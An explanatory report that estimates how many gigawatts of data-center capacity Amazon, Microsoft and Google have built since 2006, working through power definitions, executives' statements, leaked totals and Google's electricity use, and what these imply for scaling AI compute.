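# How many gigawatts of data centers Amazon, Microsoft and Google have built since 2006, and what that implies for scaling AI compute

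## What a gigawatt of data-center capacity measures

Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the leading providers of cloud computing. They run data centers, which are warehouses full of computers, and rent out storage and processing power over the internet. The industry measures a data center's size in units of electrical power, because the electricity supply limits how many machines the building can run. The gigawatt (GW), or one billion watts, is a convenient unit for a whole company. Seattle uses about one gigawatt on average, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing.

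Amazon, Microsoft and Google don't regularly publish their total capacity, so outsiders have to estimate how much they have built in two decades. The total matters for how fast AI can grow, since AI developers now plan single sites of a gigawatt or more. If the three companies' existing capacity is large compared with what AI needs, developers might expand for some time by moving into data centers that already have power. Otherwise, nearly all further growth depends on new construction.

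The two decades begin in 2006, when Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, opened its Simple Storage Service (S3) on March 14. AWS's *Happy 16th Birthday Amazon S3!* (2022) identifies S3 as the division's first generally available service. It was tiny by present standards, with original hardware of 15 racks in three data centers, according to AWS's *Twenty years of Amazon S3 and building what's next* (2026). Amazon already had data centers before it had a cloud business, and its press release for S3, Amazon's *S3 Provides Application Programming Interface for Highly Scalable Reliable, Low-Latency Storage* (2006), offered outside developers the infrastructure that already ran Amazon's own websites. Also in 2006, Google opened the first data center it had built for itself, in The Dalles, Oregon. Microsoft gave developers a test version of its Azure platform in late 2008, as Campus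 Technology's *Microsoft Azure Cloud Service Now Available* (2010) recounts, and Microsoft's *Windows Azure General Availability* (2010) announced the commercial launch in 21 countries on February 1, 2010.

### Power, energy and the size of one campus

*Measuring electricity*, a guide from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), defines watts as a measure of power, the rate at which a device uses electricity at a given moment, and a watt-hour as the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. A megawatt (MW) is one million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. A data center that drew exactly 1 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Companies usually give capacity in gigawatts and electricity use in watt-hours, and converting between the two requires knowing what share of their capacity the data centers used on average.

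Suppose the owner of an AI campus describes it as "100 MW" and means *facility power*, which is everything the campus can draw, including power for cooling, power conversion and lighting. These overheads vary widely between operators. According to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI*, cooling takes about 7% of the electricity in an efficient hyperscale data center (the very large kind that cloud companies run) and over 30% in a less efficient corporate one.

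*IT power*, or critical IT load, is the part of facility power available to the computing hardware. *Power usage effectiveness*, or PUE, is facility power divided by IT power, so a lower PUE means less overhead. Epoch AI uses a PUE of 1.4 for AI data centers at peak operation, which leaves the imaginary campus with 71 MW of IT power. Network switches and management machines use some of that, and dividing by Epoch AI's factor of 1.14 leaves 63 MW for the servers. Inside each server, ordinary processors and internal connections also use power, and dividing by 1.53 leaves 41 MW for the AI chips. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for AI work, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium.

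The owner has probably asked the local utility for more than 100 MW. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) defines grid interconnection capacity as the maximum power that a data center requests at its connection point, covering the whole facility plus design margins. The table below assumes a margin of 20%, for illustration, and an average draw of 70% of capacity.

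| What the figure measures | Size of the same campus | How to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection requested | 120 MW | Facility power plus an assumed 20% margin |
| Facility power | 100 MW | Starting assumption |
| IT power | 71 MW | Facility power ÷ 1.4 |
| Average draw over a year | 70 MW | Facility power × 70% |
| AI chips alone | 41 MW | IT power ÷ 1.14 ÷ 1.53 |

The average draw includes cooling, so it is only by coincidence that it lands next to the figure for IT power.

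Each of these conversions depends on a factor that varies between sites. For Amazon, Google and similar companies, Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 unless there is evidence for another value. Using 1.2 would raise the campus's IT power from 71 MW to 83 MW. Google's data centers averaged a PUE of 1.09 in 2025, but that figure is based on energy use over a whole year, while peak PUE is based on capacity, which must include enough cooling for the hottest days. Dividing facility capacity by 1.09 would therefore overstate how much computing hardware the campus could safely run.

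Some people use "capacity" for the power of the whole facility, and others use it only for the power available to IT equipment. In Smith, Hubbard and colleagues' glossary, "power capacity" means what a data center can supply to its servers and other IT components, which would be 71 MW for the campus in the table. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* (2025), a market-research firm's tally of large sites, also uses critical IT load. A claim of 100 MW that doesn't say which is meant could therefore describe that campus or, if the speaker meant IT power, one with 140 MW of facility power.

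*Installed capacity* is the most power that finished, energized data centers can draw, and the *load factor* is their average draw divided by that capacity. Epoch AI puts average draw at 60–80% of capacity for the AI data centers it tracks, because of idle time and maintenance. At a load factor of 70%, the imaginary campus uses about 0.61 TWh a year. The load factor also depends on the kind of work. In their central case for 2030, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues assume that AI servers run at 80% utilization when training models and 20% when answering users' requests, and that an idle server still draws a fifth of its rated power.

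Electric utilities also use load factors, and theirs look higher. In *Data Center Forecasting*, Blackwell (2025), who directs the data-center practice at Dominion Energy Virginia, the main utility in the world's largest data-center market, gives an industry load factor of about 90%. Dominion applies that percentage to billing demand, which reflects customers' metered peaks, rather than to what the buildings could draw. If the meters at the imaginary campus peak at 78 MW and average 70 MW, its load factor is 90% by the utility's measure but 70% against installed capacity. Applying the utility's percentage to the full 100 MW would give 0.79 TWh a year, nearly 30% too much.

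In *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a talk on an earlier edition of the Berkeley study, Smith (2025) warned that a facility's nameplate capacity does not necessarily match its peak load or any value that can be converted into consumption. The International Energy Agency deals with this problem by publishing installed capacity, PUE, load factor and electricity consumption side by side in the data file for *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026).

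### From announcement to working machines

A figure in gigawatts can refer to a data-center campus at any stage of development. First a company announces the campus. Then it signs contracts for land, electricity or a lease, and builders start work. Later the utility or an on-site power plant energizes the buildings, or supplies them with live power, and finally technicians fill them with computers. The announcement can come years before any computer runs.

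Announcements are the least reliable guide to capacity. Epoch AI notes that Crusoe, a data-center developer, cut its Goodnight project in Texas from seven planned buildings to as few as three or four. Contracted capacity can also far exceed use. According to its own records, the utility Dominion held engineering agreements with data-center customers for 30.1 GW in July 2025 and construction agreements for another 7.1 GW. Full electric service agreements covered 8.9 GW for that year, rising to 9.8 GW in later years. Together these agreements total about 47 GW, while Dominion expected its data-center customers' billing demand in 2025 to be 4.2 GW. The contracted total passed 48 GW in December 2025, and *Dominion Energy Secures Over 5GW of New Contracted Data Center Capacity* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports more than 5 GW of additions by August.

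Blackwell offers several reasons for the gap. Data-center companies like to have the electrical infrastructure in place before they need it. Colocation providers, which build data centers and lease the space to others, compete for the same tenants, so several may request power for the same customer's machines. Even successful projects usually take years to reach their full load, three to five for cloud companies and five to seven for colocation providers.

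Construction is easier to observe from outside, because satellite images show cleared land, then roofs, then the cooling units and backup generators that distinguish a modern AI data center from an ordinary warehouse. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's large site in Texas, takes around two years to build. Big campuses open one building at a time, so part of a site may be operating while the rest is still unbuilt.

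Data centers do not always get power and chips at the same time. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described having "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" because the company was short of warm shells, the industry's term for buildings that have power and are ready for hardware (TechRadar, *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory*). A building can also have power before its chips arrive. When Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed capacity with analysts in October 2025, he used the term for power, data centers and chips together, which is a stricter test than a live grid connection (CRN, *Amazon Q3 Results*).

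Energized capacity is the natural measure of what Amazon, Microsoft and Google have built. It excludes announced and unfinished data centers but includes powered halls that still have room for more machines. Chip counts measure a later stage, since chips have to be shipped from the factory and installed in working racks. Epoch AI allows one quarter for this when it has to infer which chips a site contains.

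### Whose capacity it is

A cloud company can own a building and everything in it, lease a building and install its own machines, or rent machines in someone else's building. The third arrangement has become common with the *neoclouds*, younger companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips, often to Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Leases and rentals make double counting easy. Suppose a landlord owns the imaginary 100 MW campus and leases 60 MW of it to Google and 40 MW to a neocloud, which rents all its machines to Microsoft. The landlord can truthfully report 100 MW, Google 60 MW, the neocloud 40 MW and Microsoft 40 MW. These figures add up to 240 MW, but the site can draw only 100 MW. A total for the three clouds should include the 60 MW that Google leases. It should include Microsoft's 40 MW if it measures the capacity Microsoft can use, but not if it measures what Microsoft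 has built.

Synergy Research Group counts owned and leased sites together. This is sensible for measuring the size of the companies' operations, but it does not show how much they built themselves. Outsiders often cannot separate the two categories because the companies tend to keep the arrangements at individual sites secret.

Some recent deals make it even harder to decide what to count as Google's capacity. In November 2026 the developer TeraWulf secured Google's backing for the debt on a campus in Kentucky, according to news items in Baxtel's *Google*, a page in an industry directory. Anthropic, an AI developer, has leased the campus for 20 years. The guarantee exposes Google to financial risk but does not make the campus Google capacity. A week earlier Oracle had agreed to sell computing time on Google's TPUs through its own cloud. As such deals multiply, a count of Google's chips will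 differ more and more from a count of its buildings.

Google's and Microsoft's totals include the capacity they use for their own services as well as the capacity they rent to cloud customers. Google's covers Search and YouTube, and Microsoft's covers Office and its other online services. Google's campus in The Dalles, for example, serves "our products and Google Cloud customers", according to a Google spokesperson quoted in *City Approves Google rebuild of original 2006 data center* (Peterson, 2026). The servers there have long held Gmail messages and photos alongside corporate data, according to The Columbian's *Google touts $1.8 billion investment in Oregon data center*. Outsiders can't divide a shared hall's electricity between cloud customers and YouTube, so they can check only whole-company totals, which will overstate the capacity that Microsoft and Google rent out.

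### Capacity ever built and capacity in service

Crews demolished Google's first data center, a 2006 building in The Dalles, in the summer of 2026, and on August 3 the city approved a 77,000-square-foot replacement. Peterson reported on August 7 that Google had confirmed the new building will also be a data center. If the old building had a capacity of 10 MW and the new one has 30 MW (both figures are invented), Google will have built 40 MW on the plot since 2006 but will have only 30 MW in service.

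This difference is probably small for the three clouds. Amazon's summary of Jassy's 2026 letter to shareholders gives data centers a useful life of 30 years or more, so most of what the companies have built since 2006 should still be standing. Most of it is also recent. Synergy Research Group found that the capacity of the 19 large internet companies it follows had doubled in less than four years by the end of 2024, so at least half of the capacity then running was under four years old.

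The machines inside wear out or become obsolete much sooner. Amazon expects chips, servers and networking gear to last five to six years. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues assume five years for AI chips and consider four to five and a half years plausible. A building that lasts 30 years will therefore hold five or six generations of hardware. AWS, for example, has moved the data in its S3 storage service through several generations of disks and storage systems since 2006.

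Replacing old servers in an existing hall adds computing power without adding gigawatts. If the imaginary campus swaps its chips for a model that does twice as much work per watt, its computing power doubles and its capacity stays at 100 MW. The building itself can limit such upgrades when an operator converts an ordinary hall to AI. Conventional server racks commonly use about 10 kilowatts each, while a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips uses over 100 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. An older hall may have enough total power but be unable to deliver enough of it to each new rack or remove the heat.

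### Training runs, AI sites and H100-equivalents

A *training run* is the long computation that produces an AI model. Many chips work together on large amounts of data, usually at high and steady load. *Inference* is the use of the finished model to answer requests. An *AI site* is one campus of data-center buildings filled mainly with AI chips. Epoch AI's working rule is to count buildings as one site if they share an operator or hardware owner and are less than about 10 kilometers apart, whether or not a network joins them into one machine.

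Because chips differ so much, analysts express a site's computing power in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* uses the unit in this sense. To calculate it, analysts divide the site's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by that of one H100, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Epoch AI's *Google The Dalles* estimates that the AI buildings Google runs in the town today have a peak rate of 3.99 × 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 202,000 H100-equivalents. Because the unit covers only peak arithmetic speed, two sites with the same score can differ in memory, networking and how much of that peak they achieve in practice.

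The number of H100-equivalents per megawatt varies widely between sites. The Google buildings have 202,000 H100-equivalents on 154 MW of IT power, or about 1,310 per megawatt. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, has 818,000 on 1,037 MW, or about 790 per megawatt. The imaginary campus, with 71 MW of IT power, would hold about 94,000 H100-equivalents at Google's ratio and about 56,000 at Amazon's. For comparison, xAI trained Grok 4, released in 2025, on about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

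## What Amazon and Microsoft have said, and what has leaked

Amazon and Microsoft often tell investors how many gigawatts they have added, but not their totals. Amazon also gives ratios between its totals in different years, which constrain estimates of AWS's capacity. Journalists have obtained two totals for Microsoft: more than 5 GW in late 2023 and about 12 GW in September 2026. The additions Microsoft reported between those dates can help show whether the two totals are consistent.

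### Amazon's additions and ratios

On October 30, 2025, Jassy told analysts that AWS had added 3.8 GW in the previous 12 months. CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation* quotes him as saying, "We're now double the power capacity that AWS was in 2022." He expected that capacity to double again by 2027. Stratechery's *Amazon Earnings, AWS and OpenAI, Did Amazon Solve Groceries?* quotes him as expecting at least 1 GW more in the last quarter of 2025.

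Amazon added 3.9 GW of power capacity in 2025, according to its summary of Jassy's 2026 letter to shareholders, which repeats the plan to double the total by the end of 2027. In July 2026 Jassy said AWS was still on pace, and Fortune (2026) gives 2025 as the base year. If the planned doubling is measured from October 2025 instead of December, the 2027 target is at least 2 GW lower, because AWS expected to add at least 1 GW between those dates.

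Jassy described the first doubling less clearly in February 2026. After saying AWS had added 3.9 GW in 12 months, he continued, "Just for perspective, that's twice what we had in 2022" (CRN's *Andy Jassy On AWS' $244B Backlog, Trainium4 And AI Chips Strategy*). If "that" means the 3.9 GW, AWS had only 1.95 GW in 2022.

This reading contradicts Jassy's statement to analysts in October that AWS's capacity had doubled since 2022. If AWS had 1.95 GW in 2022, its capacity would have at least tripled, to 5.85 GW or more, by the end of 2025, even if it had added nothing in 2023 and 2024. "That" must therefore refer to AWS's total capacity after the additions. His next sentence, "We expect to double it again by the end of 2027," also makes sense only for the total, which the shareholder letter says AWS will double.

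### How large AWS could be

Suppose AWS had *C* gigawatts at the end of 2022 and 2*C* at the end of 2025. The difference between the two totals is also *C*, and it equals everything AWS added in the three years between them:

*C* = additions in 2023 + additions in 2024 + 3.9 GW

The additions in 2023 and 2024 are unknown. If AWS closed little capacity, neither was less than zero. It is also reasonable to assume that neither was more than 3.9 GW, because the demand for AI computing that drives the current construction was still building up in those years. *C* is then between 3.9 and 11.7 GW, and AWS's total at the end of 2025 is between 7.8 and 23.4 GW.

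| Case | Added in 2023 and 2024 together | Total, end of 2022 | Total, end of 2025 | Total, end of 2027, if it doubles again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 0 GW | 3.9 GW | 7.8 GW | 15.6 GW |
| Middle case | 3.9 GW | 7.8 GW | 15.6 GW | 31.2 GW |
| Upper limit | 7.8 GW | 11.7 GW | 23.4 GW | 46.8 GW |

Neither limit is realistic. The lower one assumes that AWS added nothing in 2023 or 2024 and then 3.9 GW in 2025, and the upper one assumes that it built as fast in 2023 as in 2025. The middle case assumes that AWS added 1.5 GW in 2023 and 2.4 GW in 2024, so each year's additions were about 60% larger than the previous year's. It is also plausible that AWS's total grew by the same percentage each year, about 26%, in which case it reached 18.9 GW at the end of 2025.

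Amazon's spending plans provide a rough check on whether AWS can double its capacity from 15.6 GW by the end of 2027. Amazon spent $128 billion on capital projects in 2025 and expects to spend $220 billion in 2026, or 72% more, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). If AWS's additions rise in proportion, it will add 6.7 GW in 2026. It would then need to add 8.9 GW in 2027, a third more than in 2026. That looks feasible, because Jassy expects spending to rise significantly again in 2027, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍), a report by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

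The ends of the range fit Amazon's spending less well. Doubling from 7.8 GW would take only 3.9 GW a year, so Amazon would be spending far more without building any faster. Doubling from 23.4 GW would take 16.7 GW in 2027, two and a half times the 2026 figure. This check is crude because Amazon's budget also covers robots and satellites, prices of memory and other components have risen, and Amazon pays for land, buildings and chips 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers for using them. Still, it favors a total near the middle of the range.

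The limits also depend on Jassy's ratio, which he surely rounded. With 7.8 GW of additions over the three years, a true ratio of 1.8 would make the end-of-2025 total about 17.6 GW, and a ratio of 2.2 would make it 14.3 GW. The date of the statement matters less. If capacity had exactly doubled by the end of September 2025, the same method gives 7.6 to 20.9 GW for that date. Adding 1 GW for the last quarter gives a year-end range of 8.6 to 21.9 GW, close to the original range.

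A larger uncertainty is whether Amazon's power capacity figure measures IT power or facility power. This isn't clear from Jassy's definition, which includes chips. If the 15.6 GW is facility power, it would supply 13 GW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.2, which Epoch AI assumes for Amazon. If it is IT power, the facilities can draw 18.7 GW at the same PUE.

### Microsoft from 5 GW to 12 GW

The first leaked total for Microsoft comes from a confidential slide deck that its cloud and innovation team prepared in early 2024. Data Center Dynamics, an industry news site, summarized Business Insider's report on it. According to the deck, Microsoft had more than 5 GW of IT capacity, including over 500 MW obtained since July 2023, and planned to add 1 GW in the next six months and 1.5 GW in the first half of 2025. Unlike the deck, Microsoft's public statements do not specify IT capacity.

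Those public statements follow Microsoft's fiscal year, which starts in July. Microsoft added more than 2 GW in fiscal 2025, which ended in June 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). That is consistent with the leaked target of 1.5 GW, whether the target was for the first half of the fiscal year or the calendar year, because both periods fall within fiscal 2025.

By late 2025, Microsoft was adding capacity roughly four times as fast as in late 2023, when it took about six months to add half a gigawatt. On its January 2026 earnings call, the company reported adding nearly 1 GW in the last quarter of 2025. On the July call, Nadella said it had added "another gigawatt" between April and June (Microsoft (2026)).

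The table below adds up these figures, assuming that Microsoft carried out its plan for early 2024 and that the other two quarters of fiscal 2026 also added 1 GW each.

| Period | Added | Running total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2023 | – | 5 GW | Leaked deck, "more than" 5 GW |
| January–June 2024 | 1 GW | 6 GW | Plan in the leaked deck |
| July 2024–June 2025 | 2 GW | 8 GW | Company statement, "more than" 2 GW |
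| July–September 2025 | 1 GW | 9 GW | Assumption |
| October–December 2025 | 1 GW | 10 GW | Company statement, "nearly" 1 GW |
| January–March 2026 | 1 GW | 11 GW | Assumption |
| April–June 2026 | 1 GW | 12 GW | Company statement |

The result for June 2026 matches the total that Bloomberg published on September 10, 2026, citing people familiar with Microsoft's plans. Those people put Microsoft's current capacity at about 12 GW and its target for 2032 at more than 38 GW, according to another Wallstreetcn report, 李's *算力短缺倒逼AI基建扩张，微软拟将数据中心容量提高两倍至38GW*.

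The match is encouraging but less exact than it looks. Three of the 12 GW in the table come from a plan or from assumptions, and without them the sum is 9 GW. The total could also be higher, because the starting total and the fiscal 2025 figure are both minimums, and Microsoft had two more months to build between the end of June and Bloomberg's report. The evidence is compatible with 11 to 14 GW for early September, though an outside count of Microsoft's sites, discussed in a later section, casts doubt on the additions Microsoft reported.

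The figures may also use different definitions of power. If the 5 GW in the deck is IT power and every later figure is facility power, the starting point should be 6 GW at a PUE of 1.2, which raises the sum for June 2026 to 13 GW. If the additions are also IT power and only Bloomberg's total is facility power, the sum becomes 14.4 GW, compared with the 12 GW Bloomberg reported. The second case fits less well, but the inputs are too imprecise to rule it out. The evidence still supports a total of roughly 12 GW by some consistent measure, because Microsoft's stated additions would be unlikely to bring 5 GW to about 12 GW if it had greatly exaggerated them or left much out.

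### Whether the 12 GW includes neoclouds

Secondary reports disagree on whether Bloomberg's totals include the computing power that Microsoft rents from neoclouds. Li's article for Wallstreetcn describes the totals as covering data centers that Microsoft owns or leases, but not capacity from CoreWeave and similar providers. *消息称微软计划用时6年将数据中心容量提升超200%* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, also describes the leased part as capacity from partners other than neoclouds, and adds that neoclouds' building plans are highly uncertain.

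*Microsoft намерена получить 38 ГВт мощностей ЦОД к 2032 году* (2026), from the Russian technology site ServerNews, says the opposite, that the figures include space rented from cloud start-ups. It also lists Microsoft's agreements with CoreWeave, Nscale, Lambda and Iren.

Bloomberg more likely excluded neoclouds than included them. Both Chinese articles summarize Bloomberg directly and explicitly say that neoclouds are excluded, while ServerNews relies on a Data Center Dynamics article about Bloomberg's report. A writer could easily have taken "leased from third parties" to include neoclouds, but two writers are unlikely to have invented an exclusion that Bloomberg had not reported.

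If so, the 12 GW figure measures roughly what Microsoft has built or leased, but it understates the computing power that Microsoft can use. Microsoft's statements about "capacity" do not mention neoclouds, so the additions in the table may include their machines. If they do, the additions should sum to more than Bloomberg's total. The two totals roughly match, which suggests that neoclouds are not a large part of the reported additions, at least up to June 2026.

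### The plan for 38 GW

Reaching 38 GW would more than triple Microsoft's capacity without requiring much faster construction. Microsoft would have to add 26 GW between September 2026 and the end of 2032, or about 4.1 GW a year. If the table is right, it added about 4 GW in fiscal 2026. If "by 2032" means the start of that year, the required pace is 4.9 GW a year.

Microsoft's shorter-term target is more demanding. In October 2025 Nadella said the company would nearly double its "datacenter footprint" over two years, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent advisory firm. On the July 2026 call he said Microsoft remained on track to "roughly double our overall capacity in just two years." Doubling the table's 9 GW for September 2025 would bring Microsoft to about 18 GW by the autumn of 2027. It would have to add 6 GW in the year after Bloomberg's report, and then only about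 4 GW a year from 2028 to 2032.

A planned slowdown would be strange for a company with unmet demand. The two-year target may include neocloud capacity that the 2032 target excludes, or planners may count only the projects they can already foresee. Bloomberg's sources warned that the plan could change, because data centers take years to build and customers' preferences and technology may shift in the meantime.

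According to Li, Microsoft paused some data-center projects in early 2025 because its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, worried about building too much. Many executives later regretted the pause. Shortages forced Microsoft to restrict new cloud subscriptions in important parts of the US and Europe, and some of the lost business went to competitors.

Since then, Microsoft's commitments under leases that had not yet begun rose from $196.6 billion to $329.1 billion in the quarter to June 30, 2026, the largest quarterly jump in its history, according to 鲍 in *微软新增逾1300亿美元数据中心租约，计划将算力扩大逾两倍*. Microsoft says these leases are mainly for data centers, and that some depend on contractual conditions. The commitments make substantial growth more credible, but they mean that other companies will build much of the capacity in the 38 GW plan.

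Not all of it will be for AI. Bloomberg's report includes East US 3, a group of data centers near Atlanta that Microsoft intends mainly for general computing on ordinary processors. Microsoft expects to add about 300 MW there in 2026 and to pass 1 GW over the next few years, at a total cost of tens of billions of dollars. AI chips account for only about 2 GW of the company's current 12 GW, which matters for the later comparison with AI sites.

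### Why executives talk about gigawatts

Executives can use gigawatt figures to defend their spending. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for investments, was negative $42.4 billion in the 12 months to September 2026. Investors cannot yet see much of the revenue this spending will bring in, but they can compare the capacity added each year. When Jassy cited the 3.8 GW in October 2025, he also promised to remain "very aggressive investing in capacity because we see the demand," CRN reported.

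The same figures also help the companies explain growth rates that might otherwise disappoint, because if supply is the limit, new capacity suggests future sales. AWS's revenue grew 24% in the last quarter of 2025, and Jassy argued on the February call that this was harder from AWS's large base than faster growth would be for a smaller competitor. He also said AWS could grow faster if it had more supply. Hood made a similar argument for Microsoft in July 2026, saying that demand for Azure continued to exceed available capacity.

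Executives also cite gigawatts to claim a lead over their rivals. In July 2025, Microsoft announced its 2 GW for the year and claimed the largest global footprint of any cloud provider, with more than 400 data centers in 70 regions. Fierce Network's *Microsoft can't keep up with runaway cloud growth* reported that Microsoft was adding capacity faster than its competitors. Three months later, Amazon's results presented its 3.8 GW as more than its rivals had added. The two 12-month periods overlapped by nine months. The claims could both be true if the companies were counting different things, or if AWS added an unusually large share of its capacity in the summer of 2025. Neither company gave enough detail for investors to tell.

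These motives give executives a reason to choose flattering definitions and periods, but the numbers still have some value. A statement about capacity added in a completed quarter is a factual claim that investors can hold a company to. Targets are weaker evidence. Microsoft warns at the start of its earnings calls that results may differ materially from its predictions, which include its promise to double capacity.

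Several basic terms remain undefined:

- **Capacity.** Neither company says in these statements whether it means IT power or facility power. Microsoft's October 2025 plan to increase "AI capacity" by 80% in fiscal 2026 is even less clear, since it could refer to electrical power, the number of chips or the computing work they can do.
- **Added.** Microsoft doesn't say whether it counts a hall when the power arrives or when the servers start work. It also doesn't say whether it subtracts capacity that it has closed.
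- **Data center.** Microsoft opened 31 data centers in the quarter when it added its latest gigawatt. Dividing one by the other gives 32 MW per data center, but BTW Media points out that Microsoft did not attribute the whole gigawatt to those 31 sites. Some of it may have come from expanding older ones.
- **Ownership.** Amazon's ratios and additions come without a division between buildings it owns, buildings it leases and machines it rents from others.

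Loose wording also leads to mistakes in reports about the companies. The Stack reported Jassy's two doublings under the subheading "AWS power to triple in 5 years," although doubling twice quadruples capacity. In July 2026 Directions on Microsoft (2026) wrote of Microsoft "doubling its overall capacity in two years," but Nadella had said only that the company was on track to do so. A reader who thought the doubling was complete would conclude that Microsoft had about 6 GW in mid-2024 and 12 GW in mid-2026. Those figures happen to match the table above, but the two years in Nadella's plan began in the autumn of 2025.

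### The results of October 2026

Press coverage of the latest quarterly results gave no new gigawatt total for any of the three clouds, but Jassy told investors that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, a rate of about 2.25 million a year. If each chip needs 1 to 2 kilowatts of facility power, including its share of servers and cooling, a year's worth of chips would need 2.3 to 4.5 GW. The power per chip is an assumption, and the estimate leaves out ordinary servers, but it is compatible with the 6.7 GW estimated from Amazon's spending for all of AWS's additions in 2026.

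Amazon (2026) reported that AWS's revenue had grown 39.3% from a year earlier, its fastest growth in nearly five years. Capacity probably grew quickly too, but revenue is a poor measure of gigawatts because AI chips and ordinary servers generate different amounts of revenue per watt, and prices change.

*Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Azure revenue grew 48% and its capital spending was $45.2 billion. In July Microsoft had forecast more than $50 billion for the quarter. Capital spending is also becoming a less reliable guide to how much Microsoft builds. From July 2026 it extended the accounting life of its data centers from 15 to 25 years, which moves more of its future leases into a category that capital spending excludes. Microsoft could add the same number of gigawatts while reporting less capital spending.

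On the October call, Nadella questioned the value of growth that depends on a few large buyers of capacity. "That's not a business, as far as I'm concerned," he said of sales to "like four customers" (quoted in Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). Microsoft has a reason to say this when it is short of capacity and rivals are signing large contracts with AI developers, just as it had a reason to advertise its gigawatts a year earlier.

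Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent more than $51 billion on property and equipment in the quarter covered by the October results, D'Innocenzio reports. That sum includes land, buildings, chips and other equipment, so it can't be converted into gigawatts without knowing how Google divided it. Without an equivalent of Jassy's ratios or Microsoft's leaked totals, an estimate for Google has to start from the electricity its data centers use.

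## What reported electricity use shows

Google publishes how much electricity its data centers use each year. This number is harder to inflate than a statement about gigawatts, and Google has little reason to inflate it, because high electricity use attracts criticism. Google kept the number secret until September 2011. *Google defends its huge use of electricity* (2011), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reports that analysts speculated Google did so because it found the number embarrassing and didn't want to give competitors clues about its operations.

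The accounting firm Ernst & Young also checks Google's energy data. Its *Independent Accountants' Review Report* on Alphabet's 2025 figures says that Alphabet uses invoices, utility bills and meter readings, and estimates from floor area where it lacks them. Ernst & Young gave only limited assurance, which requires much less checking than a full examination.

### Google's use from 2010 to 2025

The first figure Google disclosed was 2.26 TWh for the whole company in 2010, according to The Spokesman-Review. Its data centers alone used 14.4 TWh in 2020 and 30.8 TWh in 2024, according to TechRadar's *Google's data centers using more power than ever before*. In 2025 the data centers used 42 TWh, 38.4% more than the year before, according to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026).

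| Year | Electricity use | Average draw | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2.3 TWh | 0.26 GW | Whole company |
| 2014 | about 4 TWh | 0.5 GW | Data centers, derived |
| 2019 | about 12.5 TWh | 1.4 GW | Whole company, derived |
| 2020 | 14.4 TWh | 1.6 GW | Data centers |
| 2022 | about 21 TWh | 2.4 GW | Data centers, derived |
| 2023 | about 24 TWh | 2.8 GW | Data centers, derived |
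| 2024 | 30.8 TWh | 3.5 GW | Data centers |
| 2025 | 42 TWh | 4.8 GW | Data centers |

The derived entries are calculated backward from reported growth. TechRadar reports that Google used about seven times as much electricity in 2024 as in 2014. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that the company's electricity demand in 2025 was roughly 3.5 times its 2019 level. The entries for 2022 and 2023 are based on the growth rates in Google's *2025 Environmental Report* (2025), 17% for 2023 and 27% for 2024.

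The 42 TWh figure for 2025 is slightly low. New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* reports an increase of 11.8 TWh over 2024, which would bring the total to 42.6 TWh. The difference is too small to affect what follows.

Google's electricity use roughly doubled from 2022 to 2025, and the growth sped up each year. Google attributes the rise to its cloud business, Search and YouTube as well as AI.

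### Converting Google's electricity use into capacity

Dividing Google's 42 TWh by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average draw of 4.8 GW, so Google must have had at least that much capacity at some point in 2025. Estimating its total installed capacity requires a load factor, the ratio of average draw to capacity, which Google doesn't publish. At the 60–80% that Epoch AI considers typical of AI data centers, 4.8 GW implies 6 to 8 GW of installed capacity.

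That range fits the middle of 2025 better than the end, because Google's use grew throughout the year and the yearly average is close to the mid-year draw. At 38% annual growth, half a year adds about 18%, so Google would have been drawing about 5.6 GW by the end of December. With the same load factors, that implies 7 to 9.4 GW of capacity.

Growth also makes the load factor less certain. A data hall that Google powered up in December counts fully toward year-end installed capacity but adds almost nothing to that year's electricity use. New data centers also fill slowly, so a company that is building quickly should have a lower load factor than one that isn't. Epoch AI's range is also for AI sites, but many of Google's servers do other work.

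Google's reported electricity use includes leased data centers, except for overhead electricity at colocation facilities, such as power for cooling. According to Ernst & Young's report, Alphabet counts the electricity its own computing equipment uses in leased space but treats this overhead separately. Alphabet reports the emissions from the overhead under upstream leased assets, a category that came to 555,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025. If the electricity behind those emissions was about as carbon-intensive as the rest of Google's supply before counting its clean-energy contracts, the missing overhead is about 1.6 TWh. Including it would raise the capacity estimates by about 4%.

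S&P Global gives a much larger number of gigawatts for Google, nearly 35 GW, but it is counting the clean energy capacity the company has under contract. This is the maximum output of wind farms, solar farms and other power plants, some of them not yet built. Wind and solar farms produce far less than their maximum on average, so this number can't be used as an estimate of data-center capacity.

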